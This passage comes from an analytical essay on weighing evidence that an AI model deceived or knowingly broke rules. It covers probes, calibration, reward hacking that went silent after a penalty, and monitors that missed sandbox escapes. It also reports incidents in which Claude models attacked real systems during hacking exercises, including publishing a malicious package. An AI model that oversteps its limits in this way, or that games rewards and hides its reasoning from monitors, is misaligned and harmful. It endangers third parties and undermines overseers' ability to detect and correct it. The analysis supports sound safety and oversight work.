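These odds reflect the mix of cases used for fitting, so the analyst divides by the odds of deception in that mix to get the likelihood ratio. If half of the fitting cases were deceptive, a calibrated probability of 0.9 (odds of 9) gives a ratio of 9. If one in ten was deceptive, the same probability gives a ratio of 9 ÷ (1/9), or 81. Skipping this step would count the prior twice. The fitting cases also need to be separate from the cases being scored. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) divides its data into ten parts and calibrates each part using the other nine.

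Calibration can reduce the error in a probe's probabilities, but not always by enough. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) examined probes that classify medical statements as correct or incorrect. The probes ranked statements well, but their probabilities were off by 0.341 on average. Logistic calibration cut the error to 0.135. In 15 of 16 conditions, the error still exceeded 0.05, the usual limit for calling a method well calibrated.

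Experts in forensic voice comparison, who assess whether two recordings come from the same speaker, check their ratios with a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. Applied to deception, it is

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over deceptive cases + average of log₂(1 + LR) over honest cases]

where LR is the ratio that the method reported for each case. A perfect method scores 0, and one that always reports a ratio of 1 also scores 1. Confident mistakes cost the most. An honest reply with a reported ratio of 95 adds about 6.6 to the second sum, compared with about 2.8 if the reported ratio was 6.

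On ordinary chat, the probe flags 95% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones, which gives it a Cllr of 0.18. Using the same likelihood ratios, 95 for a flag and 1/20 for no flag, on material where the probe flags 15% of honest replies raises its Cllr to 0.64. Recalibrating the ratios to 6.3 and 1/17 lowers it to 0.46, although the probe flags the same replies. On sarcasm, where the probe flags 87% of honest replies, the original ratios would give a Cllr of about 3, which is much worse than having no probe. A regulator could admit a probe's results only if its Cllr on cases like the one at issue does not exceed a set maximum.

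Calibrating a probe requires confirmed examples of deception, which are scarce. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) found that ten or fewer may be enough to train a useful probe, but measuring its hit rate precisely takes many more.

### Representing deception and deceiving

Even a well-calibrated probe may flag a model that represents deception without deceiving anyone. A model translating a con artist's letter, for example, has to represent deception in some form to translate it well. Zhang and colleagues' probe read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed transcripts of other agents' conduct. Its flags may be useful for monitoring, but they provide no evidence about the internal state of the agent that wrote the misleading report.

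Natarajan and colleagues argue that probes like Apollo's detect an intent to deceive. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. This shows that the probes respond more to the instruction than to the subject matter. But the standard instructions begin "Pretend you are", so the probe could be learning to recognize a deceptive character. The false alarms on recited lines suggest that this is at least part of what it learns.

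Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that researchers have enough clear examples of strategic deception to test a detector. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A bluffing poker player does this, but an opossum that plays dead is probably acting on instinct. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may also be doing something closer to instinct than to strategy.

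Another problem is that prompts can change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. If so, Gemini was sincere when it said "I am Qwen". In another series of tests, Gemini played a secret service agent lying to the president, complete with stage directions, and almost always dropped the role when asked.

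Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by looking for knowing falsehoods instead of intent. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the information is in its context, for example in a tool's output; the model gives the answer consistently once researchers remove an incentive to lie; or its training required it to learn the fact. An adjudicator could adopt this test, but it would miss a model that misleads people with true statements. Smith and colleagues point out that role-play and changed beliefs also make falsehoods harder to detect.

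Experiments that alter the activations could show whether the feature a probe reads contributes to the deception. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a model's activations encode from what the model causally uses, and finds both kinds of evidence mostly missing for AI agents. If altering the feature didn't change the deception, that wouldn't discredit the probe. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that deception can be detectable without being controllable, so a signal may reliably indicate deception without causing it.

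### Can internal evidence prove a breach?

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that internal evidence alone is unlikely to persuade people to take action that requires sacrifices. He imagines that a well-tested method indicates an AI's action would do serious harm, probably deliberately, but no human can see how, even after an explanation. He doubts that decision-makers would act on this finding, or on a deception probe that fires suspiciously. He thinks the case for misalignment must rest at least partly on behavior that many people can understand. Internal tools could still help investigators find such behavior or support one interpretation of it.

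This claim is about persuasion and doesn't imply that the evidence is weak. The Adams juries convicted on a laboratory match they couldn't inspect. But in that case everyone knew a crime had taken place, and the match only had to identify the culprit. Laboratories can also test DNA methods on samples from known people. A probe used as evidence of a model's hidden plan has neither advantage. Greenblatt allows that internal evidence might trigger commitments made in advance, and a red line with an agreed standard for admitting probe evidence would be such a commitment.

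*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* makes the opposite case. Psychology and biology narrow down the processes that could explain a person's behavior. Researchers know much less about which processes are plausible in language models, and irrelevant details such as prompt formatting can change the result. Several explanations may therefore predict the same behavior about equally well, so the likelihood ratios between them would be close to 1. The paper argues that mechanistic evidence, which concerns a model's internal representations and computations, can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behavior.

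*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that a model that recognizes tests and complies only during them may produce exactly the same distribution of test results as a compliant model. Every test result then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so running more tests would not change the odds. The theorem matters less after an incident, because investigators then have evidence of how the model behaved outside the tests.

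The two models that denied a hidden goal are a good test of both positions. The denial had a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probe's flag had a ratio of 31, so the internal evidence helped distinguish the lie from the honest denial when the behavior could not. With prior odds of 1 to 9, a flag would raise the probability of a lie to 78%, which is well below 95% but enough to justify a closer look. However, the researchers could calculate the ratio of 31 only because they knew which model had the goal, and without such cases the strength of the same score would be unknown.

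That gives critics of purely internal evidence a good argument that doesn't depend on what people find persuasive. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that current methods are too fragile unless researchers ground them in demanding behavioral tests. The results on sarcasm and square brackets support this. They also show that irrelevant details affect probes, which weakens the claim that internal evidence avoids this problem.

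To test a charge of knowing deception, investigators could try to repeat the hidden-goal experiment on the accused model. They would train some copies to know the disputed fact and others to be sincerely mistaken about it, have both groups make the same statement, and count how often the probe flagged each group. The developer would probably have to provide the copies, and the extra training might change what the probe measures.

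## The Claude Mythos 5 package attack: reasoning, actions and internals in conflict

When Anthropic investigated Claude Mythos 5, it read the model's reasoning, asked the model questions, reran edited versions of the transcript and examined internal activity, and the results conflict. It did not try the experiment with trained copies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, reports these results and covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate incident in a UK government test.

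### From a hacking exercise to a real attack

The exercise was a "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model must break into a target, here a fictional company, and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access but did not say which systems were off limits. About 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, the model found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access to the real internet.

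It then read in a document that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had registered that package's name on PyPI. Mythos 5 decided to register the name, publish malicious code under it and wait for the company to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution.

Publishing the package took more than 1,300 further actions. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers required a phone number. To pay for a number, the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked and published three versions of the package. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes the 15 outside systems that had installed it by then all belonged to security vendors that scan new packages for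 malware, including the one whose database the model entered. Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from July 30, explained the attack by what the model had written. Claude believed the package registry was part of the simulation, it said, and that belief was arguably reasonable because the instructions had ruled out internet access. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.)

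A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) raised the possibility of motivated reasoning. The company had not yet worked out whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their environment was real.

In September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the attack to biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's actions, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and no attempt by the model to hide what it had done.

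This new explanation doesn't settle whether the model knew what it was doing. People often sincerely believe what suits them, and a model with a biased view of the evidence might be sincere too. A biased but sincere belief would be a defense under a rule against knowing attacks, but probably not under a rule against reckless ones.

### Sincere or doubting?

Suppose a red line forbids a model from attacking a system that it represents as possibly real. Either Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, or it went ahead despite doubts. An adjudicator would have to decide how much doubt is enough to break the rule. At action 81, the model wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". If any doubt is enough, that remark nearly proves a violation at that moment. But when researchers paused the transcript there and asked for the probability that the target was real,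 the model answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Under a rule that required a probability of at least 10%, those answers would count in the model's favor.

The adjudicator would also have to specify a time, because the model's answers changed as the run went on. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the package attack, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and when the model published the package, around action 1,400, it was close to zero. A model could have had doubts when it chose the plan and lost them by the time it carried it out.

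Suppose the charge concerns the decision to attack, around action 67, and the rule requires a probability of at least 10%. Two imaginary analysts assess the evidence, one who tends to trust the model's reasoning and one who is suspicious of it. A likelihood ratio above 1 favors doubt, and a ratio below 1 favors sincerity. Their ratios are illustrative because Anthropic published only percentages.

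### What the model wrote

In the trace, the model described the results of its actions as part of a simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether they were simulated 27% of the time. Anthropic found only three cases, about 1% of all actions, where the model clearly labeled a result as a sign of the real internet. The remark about bot protection was one of them. In the next action, the model wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and not okay, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was fake.

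The model had poor reasons for believing the environment was staged. Anthropic reports that it did not recognize the organizations that had issued the security certificates for its connections, though they were genuine, and that it treated the systems' 2026 date as proof of staging. When security scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

A sincere model would very likely call its surroundings a simulation. The trusting analyst thinks a doubting model would do so much less often and assigns a ratio of 1/3. The suspicious analyst thinks a doubting model that wanted to finish its task would write the same thing, and assigns a ratio of 1. The model's poor reasons for the claim don't help much in choosing between these ratios, since they could come from a sincere model that reasoned badly or a doubting one looking for an excuse.

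### The same evidence without the context

Anthropic then showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate instance of the same model. These instances judged that 79% of the results likely came from real systems, compared with about 1% in the original trace. Mythos 5 was therefore able to recognize the signs that a result came from a real system.

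The ratio of 79% to 1.1%, about 72, is not a likelihood ratio for doubt, because both percentages describe how Mythos 5 interpreted the results, and neither is the probability of the evidence given that the model was doubting or sincere. The comparison is also uneven, because researchers asked the separate instances a direct question, whereas the original model raised the subject on its own. But this explains little of the gap. Even among the actions where the original model took a position in its trace, it called the result real only about 1.5% of the time.

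The missing context explains more, because the separate instances had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction gave the original model a good reason to discount realistic details. Suppose it started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the internet was real, and each result was three times more probable on the real internet than in a simulation. After one result the odds would be 3 to 1,000, so the model would be right to treat the result as part of the simulation. Seven independent results would raise the odds to 2,187 to 1,000 in favor of the real internet, and that conclusion would then be wrong. Mythos 5 received hundreds of results. They weren't independent, since a good enough replica of the internet would produce them all, but such a replica was itself improbable.

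The gap is therefore good evidence that the model reasoned badly, but much weaker evidence that it had doubts, because a sincere model influenced by its instructions could have made the same mistake. Anthropic also does not report how often the separate instances would mistake results from a genuine simulation for real ones. If they did so 70% of the time, the 79% would mean very little. The trusting analyst assigns a likelihood ratio of 1 and the suspicious analyst assigns 1.5.

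### What the model said when asked

Anthropic takes the 88% peak as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful. This is the most direct evidence of doubt near the decision, and the suspicious analyst gives it a ratio of 3. But in another experiment, researchers asked a similar question just before the model committed to the plan, and only 10% of the answers acknowledged possible real-world impact. Mythos 5 also often gave different answers to "What's going on?" and "Are you connected to the real internet?", and a pointed question may create the doubt it is meant to detect. The trusting analyst therefore assigns a ratio of 1.

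When researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not see, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. A model that was hiding doubts might well admit them in private, but a sincere model that was sensitive to wording might also change its answer, and 73% of the private answers still did not acknowledge harm. The ratio of the two shares, about 2.1, compares two ways of asking the same model, so it is not a likelihood ratio for doubt either. To get one, researchers would have to try the private wording on models that they knew to be sincere and see how often it had the same effect. Anthropic says the effect is not large. The trusting analyst gives this evidence a likelihood ratio of 1, and the suspicious analyst gives it 1.5.

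Some of the answers contradicted each other. When Mythos 5 acknowledged some chance of harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it changed its answer to say that its surroundings were certainly simulated, and it stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. The model may also have had no stable belief to report and produced whatever answer fitted the latest question. It would then have been neither sincere nor doubting, and the rule would need a provision for that case.

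### What it did when researchers edited the transcript

To find out what caused the attack, researchers reran Mythos 5 many times from two points in the transcript, action 58, when it was only exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to the attack. They changed the evidence at those points, adding signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details, in some reruns and signs that it was fake in others. Another language model classified the results.

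When signs of reality were added at action 67, the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the exercise, stayed at about 45%. At action 58, the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed between roughly 74% and 89%. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

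If the model attacked only because it was sure that nothing was real, doubt should have made it attack less often. It didn't, which is evidence that the model was reckless. This is weaker evidence that the model had doubts during the incident, because the researchers introduced the doubts they tested. A model that had attacked despite doubts during the incident would probably do so again, say with a probability of 0.9. A model that had sincerely believed nothing was real would attack despite doubts only if it was also reckless. The trusting analyst puts that probability at 0.6, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the suspicious analyst puts it at 0.3, which gives a ratio of 3.

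Researchers then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. In these reruns, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do it. The line would have been no news to a model already certain that the internet was real, so the change in behavior is strong evidence against certainty. It is only weak evidence against doubt, because a model willing to take a risk may still stop when the harm is certain. The trusting analyst assigns 0.5 and the suspicious analyst 0.8.

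The model may also have continued mainly because it had already started. In another set of reruns, researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the message came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Without the message, the model never stopped. If a few turns of activity can override an explicit instruction, they may also override doubts, which would make the model's failure to react to signs that the situation was real weaker evidence of what it believed.

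### Claude Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

The same method gave a clearer result for Claude Opus 4.7. Its task was to find the name of a user on a fictional company's chat application. After failing, the model came across a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded its user records and deleted an account. Anthropic found four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked this company.

Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the website was real. In response to researchers' questions, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said it had permission to access the system 75% of the time. Its reasoning and answers would come close to proving a breach of a rule against knowingly attacking real systems. If the rule instead prohibited knowingly attacking without permission, the adjudicator would have to decide whether the model sincerely believed it had permission.

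The edited transcripts suggest that Opus 4.7 did not already know that it lacked permission. Before any editing, it acted against the real website in about 69% of reruns. Adding a domain record that showed a years-old business left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. Adding a banner that said access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and the model mostly just read pages. A note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. If the model had known, the banner should have made little difference.

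Its belief was still careless. The model questioned who owned the site, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of reruns. When researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that the permission did not. On average, it estimated a 25% probability that the company was unconnected to the exercise. Opus 4.7 would probably break a rule that required reasonable grounds for believing it had permission, but it might not break a rule against knowing violations.

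The third incident shows that a single run can be misleading. An internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It broke into an unrelated company's system, later recognized that the company was real, and stopped. In July, Anthropic tentatively treated this as a possible sign that more advanced models respond more appropriately. But when researchers reran the transcript from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. An adjudicator who gave the model much credit for stopping would be relying on an unusual outcome.

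The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It tried to stop seven more times before the run ended, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. It never called its surroundings a simulation, but 87% of its reasoning passages treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than the other three, largely because the model tried to give up.

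### Signs of uncertainty inside the model

Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 did not write down. One, the template lens (T-lens), compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word in a large body of text. A close match with the average for "perhaps", for example, suggests the model was representing something like uncertainty. In sentences that called the environment a simulation, words expressing uncertainty were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

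The first figure is about 1.4 times the second, but 1.4 is not the likelihood ratio for doubt, because neither percentage is the rate for a model known to be doubting or known to be sincere. Researchers would need to know how often a gap of this size appears in each kind of run. For example, if it appeared in 60% of doubting runs, the ratio would be 1.2 if it also appeared in 50% of sincere runs, and 6 if it appeared in only 10% of them. The published figures are compatible with either ratio.

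Confusing the two kinds of ratio could have large consequences. Suppose an analyst treated 11.6% as the rate for doubting models and 8.2% as the rate for sincere ones, and then counted each token position as independent evidence. In a sample of 1,000 positions with 116 elevated, the combined ratio would be

(0.116 ÷ 0.082)¹¹⁶ × (0.884 ÷ 0.918)⁸⁸⁴ ≈ 970

That would be very strong evidence of doubt, but it would rest entirely on a mistake. The gap also has an innocent explanation. The model had concluded from clues that "This is a simulation", and a sincere model that was 95% sure of it might well represent "probably". The trusting analyst gives the T-lens result a ratio of 1, and the suspicious analyst gives it 1.5.

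### Reading activations in sentences

Natural language autoencoders produced the more striking internal evidence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the autoencoders' descriptions usually have the right theme even when some details are made up. Claims that recur across neighboring tokens are more likely to be true, so researchers look for repeated themes instead of relying on single statements.

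Researchers can sometimes check a theme in the descriptions against something outside the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired English translations of questions with answers in the original language. Beliefs can't be checked this way because nobody can observe them directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the inputs in ways that should change the belief. When they made a test more realistic, for example, the descriptions indicated that the model was less suspicious of being tested.

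Anthropic also reported that descriptions indicated Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. If Claude hardly ever suspects a test in real conversations, the false-alarm rate for this kind of reading is below about 1%.

Anthropic reports no comparable figure for Mythos 5. The model explicitly called its environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description contained a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. At one point, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page for the payment company Stripe, but according to the description, a real Stripe page had loaded.

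We can't calculate a likelihood ratio for the 44 readings until someone measures how often the same signal appears when a model sincerely and correctly says it is in a simulation. The table shows what several possible rates would imply. It uses 19% as the rate for a doubting model, which is a guess, and a 10% prior probability of doubt.

| Assumed rate in sincere cases | "Real" readings expected in 234 actions | Illustrative ratio for one reading | Probability of doubt after one reading |
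|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 19 | 68% |
| 5% | 12 | 3.8 | 29% |
| 10% | 23 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 19% | 44 | 1 | 10% |
| 30% | 70 | 0.6 | 7% |

At a false-alarm rate of 30%, the readings would favor sincerity. A rate that high is plausible because "real" has several meanings. A description of a real Stripe page might mean that the page worked or that it looked like Stripe's, and a model in a good simulation would see many such pages. Multiplying the ratio by itself 44 times would also be wrong, because the readings come from one tool applied to one run. The trusting analyst assigns the whole set a ratio of 1, and the suspicious analyst assigns it 4, which is close to the ratio for a single reading at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

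The autoencoder's descriptions also seemed to show Mythos 5 making excuses. Of 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless, 103 (4%) had descriptions that repeatedly contained phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that these descriptions may only summarize the text, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated and would probably have continued.

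For the internal research model, Anthropic did look for a comparison group. It found signs of excuse-making in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on with its task. It found none in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and chose to stop. On this question, however, there were only 15 answers in which the model ruled out attacking a real target and did not carry on. If those 15 were the comparison group, and signs of excuse-making were as common in them as in the 210, there would still be a 48% chance of finding none.

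### Which methods Anthropic trusts

Anthropic trusts the trace and the answers to follow-up questions most because these methods are the most familiar. Results from the edited transcripts and the internal readings are sensitive to how researchers carry out those methods, and they leave more room for interpretation.

This order is open to challenge because the two methods Anthropic trusts most depend on the model identifying why it acted and reporting it honestly, which is in dispute. Anthropic relied on the trace for the explanation it later withdrew, and the same trace led one of its automated monitors to classify the attack as harmless. Edited transcripts and internal readings do not depend on the model's own account, but Anthropic's caution about the internal readings is reasonable while their false-alarm rates are unknown. No method in this case is both familiar and independent of the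 model's account.

Anthropic also used language models to classify many of the results, and its staff could not check every classification by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a classifier that is too strict or too lenient will usually distort both conditions in the same way. The rise from 11% to 88% in the edited transcripts is therefore more reliable than a single percentage such as the 19% of actions with a "real" reading.

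### Combining the evidence

The two analysts can now multiply their ratios.

| Evidence | Trusting analyst (illustrative) | Suspicious analyst (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace: calls its surroundings a simulation | 1/3 | 1 |
| Out of context: 79% of results judged real, against about 1% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Questions: up to 88% of answers acknowledge real impact near the decision | 1 | 3 |
| Private notes: acknowledgment of harm rises from 13% to 27% | 1 | 1.5 |
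| Edited transcripts: signs of reality don't reduce attacks | 1.5 | 3 |
| Edited transcripts: stands down when told unambiguously | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| T-lens: uncertainty words at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Autoencoder: "real" readings in 44 of 234 actions | 1 | 4 |
| Together | 0.25 | 97 |

If both start from even odds, the trusting analyst puts the probability that the model had doubts at 20% and the suspicious analyst puts it at 99%. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, they get 3% and 92%. Neither analyst assigned an extreme ratio to any single item. They differ by at most a factor of four on each one, but the suspicious analyst's ratio is higher wherever they differ, and the differences multiply to a factor of almost 400. The suspicious analyst's combined ratio is probably too high, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the items are independent. The answers and the reruns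 all came from one model, and its tendency to continue what it had started could have affected most of them.

The internal readings could decide the case for the suspicious analyst. Without those readings, which are the last two rows of evidence, that analyst's combined ratio is 16. Starting from even odds, this gives a probability of 94%, just short of a 0.95 standard. With them, the probability easily meets the standard, so an adjudicator's finding would depend on the two items whose false-alarm rates nobody has measured.

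Anthropic may already have the material to measure one of them. It built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs. In about three-quarters of those harmful runs (roughly 90), the model appeared to treat the whole environment as a simulation, which it was. Researchers could run the autoencoder on these transcripts and count the "real" readings. They would still have to assume that the model was sincere in those runs, and the simulation might produce fewer false alarms than the internet would if it looks less real.

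The count could change either analyst's estimate. If "real" readings turned up in only 1% of the statements that called the environment a simulation, the trusting analyst would have to replace a ratio of 1 with one closer to 19. Starting from even odds, that would raise the probability of doubt from 20% to 82%. If they turned up in 19%, the suspicious analyst would have to drop the ratio of 4, and the total ratio would fall from 97 to 24.

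## Google's penalized training run: what a clean reasoning trace is worth

The two analysts of the Mythos 5 attack assigned likelihood ratios of 1/3 and 1 to the model's talk of a simulation, because neither knew how often a guilty model writes innocent-looking reasoning. In October 2026, Google published a measurement of that kind for a milder form of misconduct, taking shortcuts during training.

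Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a reward without doing what the task was meant to require, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model wrote about shortcuts less but kept taking them. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write while reasoning.

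### What each percentage measures

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent. The share of reward hacks that were silent, meaning that the model took the shortcut without mentioning it, rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

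The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of the hacks, not of all solutions. The 61% measures vocabulary, and it is easy to misread as a fall in the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed. The other figures imply a much smaller fall. If hacks became 26% more common and the share that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, the number of openly mentioned hacks changed by a factor of

1.26 × 0.636 ÷ 0.888 ≈ 0.90

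which is a drop of about 10%. The same calculation for silent hacks, 1.26 × 0.364 ÷ 0.112, gives about 4.1. Anyone tracking only the vocabulary would have thought the problem was shrinking while silent hacks quadrupled.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the drop.

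### The ratio for silence

Call a trace clean if it contains no mention of the breach. Let s be the share of breaches that come with a clean trace, and c the share of innocent runs that do. The likelihood ratio for a clean trace is

s ÷ c

We take s from Google's figures and assume that c is 99%, because a model that takes no shortcut rarely writes about taking one. At the start of the run, the ratio is 0.112 ÷ 0.99, so a clean trace divides the odds of a shortcut by about 9. At the end, it divides them by 2.7.

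Shortcuts also became more common during the penalized run, which raises the prior probability that a solution contains one. If the model took shortcuts in 20% of its solutions at the start (an invented figure), it took them in about 25% at the end. Among solutions with a clean trace, the share with a shortcut would have risen from under 3% to 11%.

A trace that mentions a shortcut loses much less of its value as evidence. Its ratio, (1 − s) ÷ (1 − c), falls only from 89 to 64. Like the ratio for a probe's flag, it depends heavily on how often honest models produce the same evidence. If they considered and rejected a shortcut in 10% of runs, the 89 would drop to 8.9. The ratio for a clean trace would hardly change, so an investigator who wants to know what a clean trace is worth should put most of the effort into measuring s.

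Measuring s requires a way to recognize breaches without reading the trace. If reviewers relied on the trace to find some of the hacks, they would have missed silent ones, and the true values of s would exceed 11.2% and 36.4%. Even reviewers who looked only at solutions would miss any hack that was not visible in them. The figures also come from one small run on training tasks, and a model might be more or less open about a cyberattack than about a shortcut on a training task.

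The same formula covers any evidence that favors the accused. Because c cannot exceed 1, such evidence can divide the odds by at most 1 ÷ s, even if innocent parties always produce it. In arms control, for example, a search that finds no radioactive debris is evidence against a suspected nuclear test only to the extent that a real test would have left debris for the searchers to find.

### Which conduct leaves a written record

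Silence about some conduct is more common than it was in either stage of Google's run. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answer to questions. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it acknowledged this only one time in four on average. That puts s at 75%, so a trace that doesn't mention the hint divides the odds that the model used it by just 1.3.

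A model can follow a simple hint without working anything out, so it has little reason to mention the hint in its reasoning trace. In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models from six families and found that they often followed simple hints without admitting it. When using the hint required computation, the rate of unadmitted use was close to the baseline. A clean trace should therefore be better evidence against a long, carefully planned breach than against a quick one.

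That distinction protects less conduct as models get better at reasoning without writing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reviewed this trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and used mathematics problems to estimate how much work a model can do without written steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. A model may therefore be able to commit a breach without the written plan it once needed.

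Models are also getting better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure ability under instruction, and AISI has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little such control. In November, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text could do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, can increase its control over what it writes, and so can training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues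 call unwritten reasoning ability and control over written reasoning imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would work, but they expect traces to become harder to monitor as models improve.

A developer can weaken traces as evidence without penalizing them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that rewarding a model for answers that look good could also change its reasoning, because the same parts of the network often produce both. Developers who use traces to find and fix loopholes in training could also end up favoring models whose traces don't reveal the loopholes. In both cases, s could have risen even though the developer could truthfully say that it had never trained on the reasoning.

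### What a silent monitor is worth

Companies often use one AI model to monitor another, so an adjudicator may receive a report that the monitor raised no alarm. Naru News describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment on a trick in which a model quit its tests early to make them appear to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions missed 40% of these cases, and one also given its reasoning missed 5%.

AISI's more recent experiment had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. Refusals help estimate how likely the model is to attempt an escape, but they don't belong in s, which concerns only the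 attempts. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

The table shows what each result would imply if innocent runs almost always looked clean.

| Clean result | How often it appears despite the conduct | Divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, start of Google's run | 11.2% | 9 |
| Trace, end of Google's run | 36.4% | 2.7 |
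| Trace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet using a hint | About 75% | 1.3 |
| OpenAI monitor that read actions and reasoning | 5% | 20 |
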